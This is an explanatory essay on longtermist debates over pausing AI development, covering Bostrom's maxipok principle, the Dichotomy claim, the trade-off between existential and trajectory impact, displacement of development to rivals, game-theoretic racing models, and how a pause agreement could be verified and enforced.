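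Bostrom answered in an email that Beckstead printed below the essay. He wrote that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, but will eventually arrive at "do what is best", which helps no one. He said that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, since getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state counts as one. He added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they vary continuously between the two, people need "a more complicated calculation". He thought that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best path over time, but accepted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and make the long-run outcome correspondingly better or worse.

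Bostrom makes a similar concession in his 2013 paper. He notes that a small but persistent inefficiency adds up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future, so a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting to make later civilization slightly more efficient. Such a lasting gain in efficiency would be a trajectory change in Beckstead's sense. Bostrom and Beckstead therefore agree on much of the principle and differ mainly about how many of the likely futures fall between the best and worst outcomes.

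### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates the two ways of affecting the future. It compares an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which people waste the time or money under their control. The symbols are:

- *Px*, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action
- *Pb*, the same probability at the baseline
- *Kx*, the expected value of the future if they take the action and no existential catastrophe happens
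- *Kb*, the same expected value at the baseline

If a future with an existential catastrophe counts as zero, the action has an expected value of *Px* × *Kx*, and the baseline has an expected value of *Pb* × *Kb*. Adding and subtracting *Px* × *Kb* splits the difference between them into two parts:

overall impact = (*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The break-even formula for delay assumed that *Kx* and *Kb* were equal, apart from the later start. Neither formula includes any benefit from making a catastrophe less bad, for example by giving AI systems values that would lead them to build a better civilization if they took over.

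MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary case to show that the two impacts can conflict. In it, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are considering forming a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

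| | No world government | World government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of avoiding catastrophe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if there is no catastrophe | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so forming the government has a net impact of −0.04, a loss of about 4% of the future's value. On the Earth-only estimate, that is as bad as losing 400 trillion lives. Forming the government is still the better choice under Maxipok, because a 5% loss is much too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

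This conclusion depends on the danger lasting only one century. If terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving all six. A permanent world government that removed the danger would then be better, even with the 5% loss. The case shows that lowering existential risk can make the expected future worse, but not how often real policies do so.

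### Whether likely futures are all-or-nothing

MacAskill and Assadi ask whether maxipok is reliable where the stakes are highest. They examine a precise version in which any action close to the best overall must be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, any action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

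This would follow, with some modest further assumptions, from a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that the future will almost certainly have either a value near zero or some very high value, and that nothing people do can give it a value in between. If so, the only way to improve the far future much is to make the high-value outcome more likely. They take three defences of Dichotomy seriously, though it looks doubtful at first because an all-powerful dictator could presumably create a society of almost any quality.

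One of them, which Bostrom suggested in his email, is that good civilizations converge. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%, much as an object that passes close enough to a planet is pulled in. The dictator is again a problem, because he could refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind.

Rising wealth might still lead fairly selfish people to spend more on moral aims. In the model that MacAskill and Assadi discuss, a person's satisfaction is f(*x*) + g(*y*), where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before, while each unit of *y* adds about the same amount. Suppose f(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* and g(*y*) is only 0.001 × *y*. She spends her first 1,000 units on herself and everything after that on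 moral aims. If she has a million units, she spends 99.9% of her wealth on moral aims, even though she cares little about them.

The model doesn't guarantee a good future, because some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest of all, they could use any amount of wealth competing with each other. People who do spend on moral aims may have the wrong ones, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

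One forum reader defended a more limited kind of convergence, among people who want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is. They may come to agree as they share what they know. People who simply want to help chickens will not come to agree with people who simply want to help cows, because no new information would resolve their difference. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on what motivates the people in power.

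Another defence is that value has a low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion very happy, free people live at peace and there is little suffering, even among animals. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a society is close to the ceiling, perhaps most civilizations that survive will reach a similar level.

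The ceiling would have to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it but high enough to leave much to gain in the long-term future.

A more serious problem is that there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can get. In one thought experiment, a solar system is full of beings in agony, and a technology would end their civilization painlessly with probability *p* but otherwise make it ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if *p* is above 90%. (The published essay puts the condition at *p* below 10%, apparently by swapping the two probabilities.) Anyone who finds this roughly right thinks badness keeps growing as the amount of agony grows. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter more than anything else.

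If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, that can even count against human survival. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system comes close to the upper limit, filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Any chance of that outcome above about 1 in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who ignores very small probabilities could resist this conclusion only if they thought the outcome unlikely enough to ignore. A forum reader thought such futures very unlikely because people who would rather be dead could end their lives, except perhaps where somebody created suffering as a threat. This assumes that the victims would be free to die, but farm animals are not, and digital workers might not be either.

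MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about the last defence, that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all other likely uses. They call the best thing anyone could make "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. Suppose other worthwhile uses of resources produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as near-best ones. A civilization that didn't make valorium could be pleasant to live in but worth almost nothing compared with one that did.

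How good the future is likely to be depends on how future people are likely to use their resources. It isn't enough to point out that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since almost none of those arrangements are cars either, yet car makers reliably produce cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. These findings could both be true, since eating more ice cream soon adds little pleasure, while a different kind of experience, such as holding one's newborn child, may be far better than any dessert.

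MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. Someone who wouldn't clearly prefer the gamble apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best she has known. This may be a failure of imagination. People did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and minds designed for happiness might be happier than humans can imagine.

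### Divided resources and uncertainty

Dichotomy can fail even if valorium exists, because different groups may control different parts of space and only some of them may want to make it. If the groups that do control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% adds about one percentage point. That gain would be enormous in absolute terms, even though it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe.

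A forum reader thought that dividing space might favour Dichotomy instead. If there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and the total would be hard for anyone today to influence. The main task would then be to survive until the division. This is right if the groups' values vary independently, but a single early decision could affect them all. For example, the rules for claiming star systems might favour one type of society everywhere, and most groups might use AI systems descended from the same few models.

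MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives it a 50% chance, and expects futures of every quality if it is false, should give a middling future a fair chance. The objection is weaker if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose two moral views are equally likely, and the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as a typical use on one view but only ten times as good on the other. If a typical use is worth 1 on both views, the best use is worth 505 on average, so a typical use is worth only about 0.2% of the best. But if the best use is worth 1 on both views, a typical use is worth about 5% of the best on average.

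Philosophers disagree about how to compare value between moral theories, and about whether such comparisons make sense. MacAskill and Assadi warn that methods like the one that gives 505 lead to fanaticism. Anyone who uses them should also consider views on which the best use is 100,000 times as good as a typical one, then ten billion times as good. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident at each step, so the most extreme views then dominate the calculation and the expected value grows without limit.

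### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

These arguments count strongly against treating maxipok as an exact principle, but Bostrom never treated it as one. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that a heuristic cannot be true or false. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically use. He finds MacAskill and Assadi's precise version much stronger than anything he would have accepted even when he generally believed in maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as proof that they exist.

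Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins with predictable and harmful long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean avoiding them. He stresses the word "most", and accepts that a universe split evenly between a good civilization and a bad one would be an exception.

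In MacAskill and Assadi's world-government case, the government is certain to make the future 5% worse. If it instead had a 5% chance of making the future worthless and otherwise did no harm, the expected loss would be the same, but the government would raise total existential risk from 1% to 5%, and maxipok would correctly reject it. Maxipok therefore handles a small chance of ruin correctly but not a small, certain decline. Cotton-Barratt expects ruin to be the more common kind of harm, but this is an intuition, and MacAskill and Assadi have no data on the question either.

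*Beyond Maxipok* accepts a roughly dichotomous picture and still recommends a second target, "good reflective governance", meaning a process that makes good decisions reliably. A great future almost certainly requires such a process, because people would have to get many decisions right, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The process would try to preserve its own ability to decide well, so once in place it might last for a very long time. The essay warns against committing to a particular design yet. A thoughtful dictatorship that had overlooked something of great value might be just as stable, and leaving out an essential value seems more dangerous than including too many. Encouraging cooperation and a concern for truth is safer, because it makes good governance more likely without fixing its form.

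Broader aims may also be harder to agree on. One forum reader thought that the United States, China and Russia might all promise to avoid actions that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on locking in particular values, or even a particular way of making decisions. The reader feared that abandoning maxipok would lead to "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group settles the future for everybody. This is a strong objection to any plan for choosing the world's permanent values, but a weaker one to proposals to keep power spread out and delay irreversible choices, since a country that fears losing the contest has its own reasons to want both.

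### What this changes for the timing of AI

A delay can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to reduce existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi suggest using international agreements on AI, or limits on computing power, to give humanity more time to deliberate before a lock-in. If survival is 90% likely with or without a two-year pause, then on the Earth-only estimate the pause breaks even if it makes the surviving future about 1 in 63 million better. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on any decision that could change the future's expected value by 0.1%, and an improvement of that size would be thousands of times larger than the pause needs to break even. A government that counts only people alive now would count almost none of this benefit, because nearly all of it goes to people not yet born.

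Such an improvement is harder to predict than a fall in extinction risk. To say that two more years would lead to better permanent institutions, a forecaster has to predict who will use the time, what they will decide and whether their decisions will last. Gan estimated this for safety research, but nobody has made even a rough estimate for a pause.

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a reason to think that the time gained by a pause could be valuable. He writes that a good future requires technology, insight and global coordination, and that the shortest path to it may not be the best. A civilization that gained certain technologies before it had enough insight and coordination might be doomed. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI helps if insight and coordination improve during it. If governments spent a two-year pause quarrelling, they could face the same decisions later with less trust in each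 other.

A delay can also be the wrong choice even though it lowers existential risk. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but governments could enforce it only by creating an authority that permanently made the future 2% worse. If surviving without that authority has a value of 1, the pause would lower the expected value of the future from 0.9 to about 0.892. It would raise expected value only if the permanent loss were less than about 1.1%. Conversely, starting from the same 10% risk, a delay that raised existential risk by half a percentage point but made the surviving future 1% better would increase expected value, even though it would violate maxipok.

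Someone whose main worry is a bad lock-in might prefer to postpone particular decisions instead of AI itself. MacAskill and Assadi propose that treaties on space resources or the rights of digital minds should expire unless governments renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban claims to territory in space. Medical research could continue under these measures, so they would avoid most of the harm a pause would do to people. However, they would hold only if nobody used advanced AI to override them. They also would not postpone the choice of values for the first human-level AI systems, which MacAskill and Assadi list among the choices that could affect the future indefinitely. Developers make that choice when they train the systems, so they can delay it only by training them later.

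## How delay could make the long-term future worse

Training advanced systems later would postpone the choice of their values, but it could also change who makes that choice and how rushed they are. Longtermists can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause. They can argue that a pause would give less careful developers the lead, intensify a race, leave the future governed by worse values, or never end. Each of these effects could do as much harm as the catastrophe that supporters of a pause hope to prevent.

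### Losing the lead

Displacement is the shift of AI development to other developers or countries when some slow down. The main worry with an American pause is displacement to China. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese developers had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected, and with much cheaper models.

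If American developers stopped, their lead would last longer than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers would gradually run out of things to copy. Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower whose monthly progress has two parts:

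progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *δ* is about 0.106, so copying alone closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. Gan sets the inputs so that catching up with a halted leader takes 12 months, to match the AI Futures Project's estimate. The model therefore doesn't independently support that figure, but it does show how much the catch-up time depends on chips. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

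How long the United States could safely pause on its own depends partly on how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for China to catch up. It warns of an authoritarian victory "on the back of American compute".

On these estimates, a unilateral American halt would delay the world's most capable systems by about a year. During the second year of a two-year pause, China could be developing systems more powerful than any in the United States. The pause would then change who takes the risk but do little to postpone it further.

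Whether this raises the total risk depends on how careful the new leader is. Suppose catastrophe is 10% likely if an American developer reaches advanced AI first and 20% likely if a rival does, and the Americans have a 90% chance of being first. The total risk is 11%. A pause that cuts the American figure to 8% but gives the rival a 40% chance of being first raises the total to 12.8%. The pause lowers the total only if the rival's chance of being first stays below 25%. If the rival were as careful as the Americans were before the pause, the total would start at 10%, and losing the lead couldn't raise it above that.

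A government could also end its pause early. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, and thinks China might slow down too because it also wants AI to be safe. American companies can't yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also recommends securing today's algorithms and data. If leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only what the open-source community knew, which might be several months behind.

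The design of a slowdown also matters. Gan tests a cap on monthly risk and a rule that developers may use only older models for AI research. Both make the leader's systems safer, but they raise the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

### Racing with less time to spare

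A company that is six months ahead can spend five months testing a new system and still release it first, but not if it has already used four months of its lead on a pause that its rivals ignored. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between countries would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

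Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when competitors would slow down of their own accord. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any moment, from zero up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger grows or stays the same as the system gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

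e^(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Its own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*.

If both firms race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, and if both keep to the safety threshold, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Keeping to the threshold together lowers each firm's growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate.

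| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two losses | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In one numerical example, the two losses are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, pacing together is worth about 16% more to each than racing together. But if a leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither will pace alone if it expects the other to race.

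Firms in this model care only about profits, so they may race at levels of danger that a totalist would find intolerable. A hazard too low to worry shareholders could still mean the loss of trillions of future lives in expectation. The model also fixes the speed of safety progress, so racing firms can't neglect safety to move faster. Fudenberg and Koh mention an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the incentive to finish first leads developers to sacrifice safety.

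#### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies are already racing, so a pause by one of them need not make the race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. When they race, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's single-company model. The rule that would be best for the three companies jointly extends development to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%.

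If one company adopts the slow pace alone, the others cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. But when the prize is small compared with what each company would have without it, a modest slowdown by one makes the others speed up. The size of these effects depends on the assumed 75% risk.

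In the same model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately publish every capability discovery, because none can then get ahead. But publishing would also help foreign rivals, so it could make displacement worse even as it reduces racing at home.

#### Whether AI is an arms race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses a simple game to question the comparison between AI development and an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any weapon-building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units.

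Each player now does better by copying the other. Building alone has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if neither builds. But if the other player is building, a player loses ten units by abstaining and an average of six by building too.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and joining a rival who is building is worthwhile if it is below 90%. If concern for the far future raised each player's loss from destruction to 1,000 units, the first threshold would fall to about 0.9%, but the second would stay at 90%, because one builder is enough to cause the disaster and abstaining would not prevent it. In this game, concern for the far future gives both sides a strong reason not to start building, but no reason to stop if the other side continues.

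Stopping alone can make sense if it makes the rival's system safer. In another of Grace's examples, an unaligned AI has a 14% chance of turning out badly, and the other player puts everything into speed. Half of the safety work carries over to that player, but someone who works only on safety is certain to lose the race. Suppose the shared work gives the winner's AI a 50% chance of being aligned, and the winner has a 5% chance of misusing an aligned system. The chance of a bad outcome is then 9.5%, compared with 14% if both race. Grace's figures are made up, but they show that losing a race can be better than winning it, even for someone who distrusts the winner.

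### Worse values in control

A rival that keeps its AI under control might still use it to build a worse future. Anthropic, which is competing for the lead, argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

The harm depends on how bad an authoritarian-led future would be. Let *a* be its value compared with that of a future led by democracies, and let *w* again be the relative value of a future after an AI takeover. If a pause lowers takeover risk by *m* percentage points and raises the chance of authoritarian leadership by *k* points, it improves the expected future when

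*m* × (1 − *w*) > *k* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose *w* is 0 and the pause lowers takeover risk by one percentage point. If the authoritarian future is half as good as the democratic one, the pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the authoritarian future by less than two points. If the authoritarian future is 90% as good, the limit is ten points. If it is as bad as the democratic future is good, the limit is half a point.

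Grace suggests that almost any group of humans helped by vast intelligence might be about as likely as any other to create a near-utopia, which would make *a* nearly 1. She imagines a friend replying that foreign leaders might be more foolish and make a badly thought-out set of values permanent. Neither view has much evidence behind it. But a government that already suppresses dissent seems less likely to discover and correct its own moral mistakes, so *a* is probably well below 1 if that government's control would be permanent.

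#### Entrenching the values people have now

A pause might also entrench present human values, which could be badly mistaken. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a deeply flawed future that looked wonderful to them. People who used a pause to design permanent rules for AI would face a similar risk.

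However, a pause doesn't by itself stop values from changing. Laws, religions and moral beliefs have always changed from one generation to the next, and the most powerful ways to prevent such change depend on the technology that a pause would delay. Building that technology sooner is a more direct way to preserve the prejudices of 2026. Delay entrenches present values only if people use the time to set up institutions that outlive them.

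People could also use the extra time to build better institutions. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends encouraging wide moral reflection before any lock-in, and spreading power so that no single country or company dominates the bodies that govern AI. A pause would give people time to do both, but it would also give a government time to tighten its control. Grace points out that geopolitics changes often, so each extra year gives countries that can't cooperate now new chances to do so. Relations can also get worse, so her argument is most persuasive if the starting position is bad, because random change is then more likely to be an improvement.

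#### An enforcement body that outlives its purpose

Someone has to enforce a worldwide pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible regime with limits on training compute, AI hardware concentrated in fewer places, restrictions on research, and international inspection. Limits on research could require especially close supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers an agreement that would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors would have to examine the training data, and they couldn't rely on the tests alone because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

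A body with such powers might keep them after the danger had passed. MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary world government to show how a small permanent loss could outweigh a reduction in extinction risk. But a pause may not need a world government. Grace mentions that many countries have restricted human cloning and genetic modification without an explicit agreement between them, even though these technologies might have made them more competitive. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

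An agreement can also start with two countries and have an end date. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarizes, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. These inspections are intrusive, but they don't require either country to accept a common government.

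### A pause that never ends

A permanent ban on advanced AI could violate maxipok, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Progress would level off at what he calls a plateau, far below technological maturity, which is the most advanced technology that could feasibly be achieved.

The size of the loss depends on how much of the future's value requires advanced technology. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century. A civilization that faced no other dangers would therefore last 10,000 centuries on average, long enough for 100 trillion lives at ten billion per century. That equals Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, but is one ten-billionth of their main estimate, which includes space settlement and digital minds. If the risk from other human-made dangers also stayed at about 9% per century,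 civilization would last only about ten more centuries on average. A permanent ban would then be nearly as bad as extinction for a totalist who expects most future lives to be lived in space.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. If a pause raises the probability of survival from 90% to 91%, and a permanent ban would have almost no value compared with the future it prevented, the pause does net harm once its chance of becoming permanent exceeds about 1.1%. Under the same assumption, a pause that raised the probability of survival from 50% to 60% could be worthwhile with up to about a 17% chance of becoming permanent.

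A permanent ban would be very hard to maintain. If governments had a 2% chance each year of lifting a ban, it would last 50 years on average and have only about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand. Bostrom similarly argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilization is to stay within a narrow range of technology, and that it will probably either reach technological maturity or collapse. A ban could last much longer under a global regime that no one could remove, but the ban is meant to stop people from building AI advanced enough to make such a regime permanent.

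Collapse is the more realistic danger, because even a temporary pause could be disastrous. If other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, only advanced AI would remove them, and a ban on it has a 2% chance of being lifted each year, then the chance of a catastrophe before the ban is lifted is about 5%. If the ban has only a 0.5% chance of being lifted each year, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 17%. To be justified, a long ban would therefore need to reduce the risk from AI by far more than a two-year pause would.

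Grace writes that "Delay is probably finite by default", and finds the idea that AI research would never restart so strange that she barely argues against it. Her examples support this view, but they also show that finite delays can be long. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, for about three decades, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A fixed end date would make an accidental ban of that length less likely, because the pause would end unless governments acted to extend it.

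### Whether slowing AI is futile

Another objection is that a pause would achieve nothing, since somebody will build advanced AI a few years later anyway. Grace thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. She lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering among the technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back. Economic pressure can also be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

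These cases show that delay is possible, but few of them resemble frontier AI, where the largest companies and two great powers expect to gain within months. A country that declines to clone people doesn't expect a rival to overtake it within a year as a result. Cloning and penicillin are therefore weak evidence about what governments would do if they thought AI could determine which country was strongest.

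She also argues that a couple of extra years would be valuable. One extra year gives the world's population eight billion person-years, so even a tiny fraction spent on AI safety would be a large amount of work. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020, and a country that had gained one year might then choose to take more. These are good arguments against the claim that a short delay is worthless, but they don't show that a particular delay would do more good than harm.

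In 2022, Grace described a near-taboo among people worried about AI on discussing a slowdown. But according to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI development soon won support from other industry leaders, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 people had signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

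Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce "a decent slow-down". So far, their support has produced much less. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as committing them to safety controls and outside audits, without penalties or limits on speed. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the companies respond by also putting more compute into capability research. Adding a common limit on research would lower the risk to about 4%.

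Grace was right that opinion could shift, but executives who believe in the danger still gain by moving faster than their competitors.

Her claim that regulators can slow AI without understanding it also needs qualifying. Clumsy rules may well slow development, but Gan's results on displacement show that slowing the wrong developer at the wrong stage can increase the risk.

### Unilateral, coordinated and verified delays

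Most of these dangers depend on how many developers slow down and whether they can check on each other. The table compares a pause by one country, an agreement that relies on trust, and an agreement with inspections.

| Danger | One country pauses | Several agree, without inspections | Several agree, with inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | Likely after about a year | Moves to secret projects and countries outside the agreement | Mostly to countries outside the agreement |
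| Racing | Resumes with a smaller lead | Returns if either side suspects cheating | Returns if inspections become too slow or costly |
| Worse values | A less scrupulous rival may take the lead | Favours whoever cheats | Inspectors may keep their powers |
| Permanent stagnation | Very unlikely, since others carry on | Unlikely, since agreements without checks tend to break down | Most possible, since it can stop everyone |

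Inspections reduce the first two dangers by making it harder for anyone to continue AI development alone, but this also makes permanent stagnation more possible. A unilateral pause can't last forever because others can continue development, and for the same reason it may not reduce the danger much.

Trust is fragile because firms can hide what they are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before either firm can see the other's progress, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that when the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

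Inspections help, but *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that they may become less effective as a pause goes on. In its model, two countries stop capability research while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years, because it would have more compute by then. The leader would therefore have less time to discover the cheating and respond, and would have to spend more on monitoring to deter it.

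Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens when the time needed to catch up drops below 6.89 months.

| Conditions | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
| --- | --- |
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
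| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

A two-year pause would outlast the agreement in the main example by about five months. If both sides did verified safety research, the pause would end about six weeks before the agreement became unsustainable. The five-year pause in Plan A is longer than any of these cases allows, so it would need even cheaper monitoring, a quicker response to cheating or slower growth in computing power.

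These dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains from cooperation and the resources it uses for monitoring, and countries might still race even when cooperation would work. Gan also counts only the resources used for monitoring, but inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might also learn military secrets. Gan cites research suggesting that such exposure is one reason arms control is rare.

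## Which measures high stakes can justify

Inspectors can catch a country breaking an agreement to pause AI, but someone must then enforce it. Governments enforce most laws with fines and prison, but they can also use mass surveillance and bombs. On the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10 million saves a billion lives in expectation. If expected value were the only guide, a government could justify killing hundreds of millions of people to achieve that reduction.

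In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagined the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The CIA doesn't know who he is or where in Germany he is. A president who took Bostrom's calculations literally might then order a nuclear attack to kill everyone in the country. Häggström found it hard to fault the calculations, but he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians using them to guide policy.

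Germany has about 84 million people. One millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten billion, so in expectation the attack would save about 120 times as many lives as it took. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation and kill 84 million, so even a strict utilitarian would reject it.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, quotes this example in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023). Torres argues that combining utilitarian reasoning with a vision of a nearly infinitely valuable future can lead sincere believers to see mass killing as justified. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that, on this view, preventing extinction would be important enough to justify "almost any means". She accepts that some longtermists oppose violence, but thinks they offer very little to keep their calculations from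 resembling those of "murderous dictators".

Haydn Belfield, in *response to torres the case against longtermism* (2021), answers that this is a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He adds that longtermists don't have to be utilitarians and that they give high priority to peace and disarmament. In reply to a related criticism, he says that good policies might lower existential risk by 1% to 10%, so longtermists don't have to rely on tiny probabilities.

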